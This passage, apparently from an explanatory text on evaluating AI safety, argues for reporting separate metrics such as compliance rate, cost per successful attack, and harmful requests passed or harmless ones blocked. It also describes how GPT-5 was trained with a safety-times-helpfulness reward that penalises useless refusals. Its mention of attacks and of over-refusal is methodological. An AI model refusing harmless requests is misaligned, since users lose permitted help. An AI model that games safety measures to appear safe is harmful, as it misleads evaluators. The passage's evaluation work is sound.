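Nguyen and colleagues argue for separate figures because a single indicator can hide each factor's contribution. A developer also needs to know which part to fix. A high compliance rate calls for better refusals, while a low price per successful attack might call for limits on repeated attempts.

One project can use both approaches for different purposes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward equal to safety multiplied by helpfulness. Training needs a single number, and the product gives little reward for a refusal that is safe but useless. The evaluation, however, reports the share of safe responses separately from the helpfulness of those responses. Multiplying the two would have hidden whether a model had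 become safer or only more helpful.

Separate figures, like the four counts from the confusion table, also let readers apply their own weights. For the request filter, the useful figures would be the number of harmful requests let through at each grade of severity, the number of harmless requests blocked, the number of attempts allowed, and the assumed prevalence of harmful requests. A reader who thinks harmful requests are ten times rarer than the developer assumed could then check whether the filter is still worth having.
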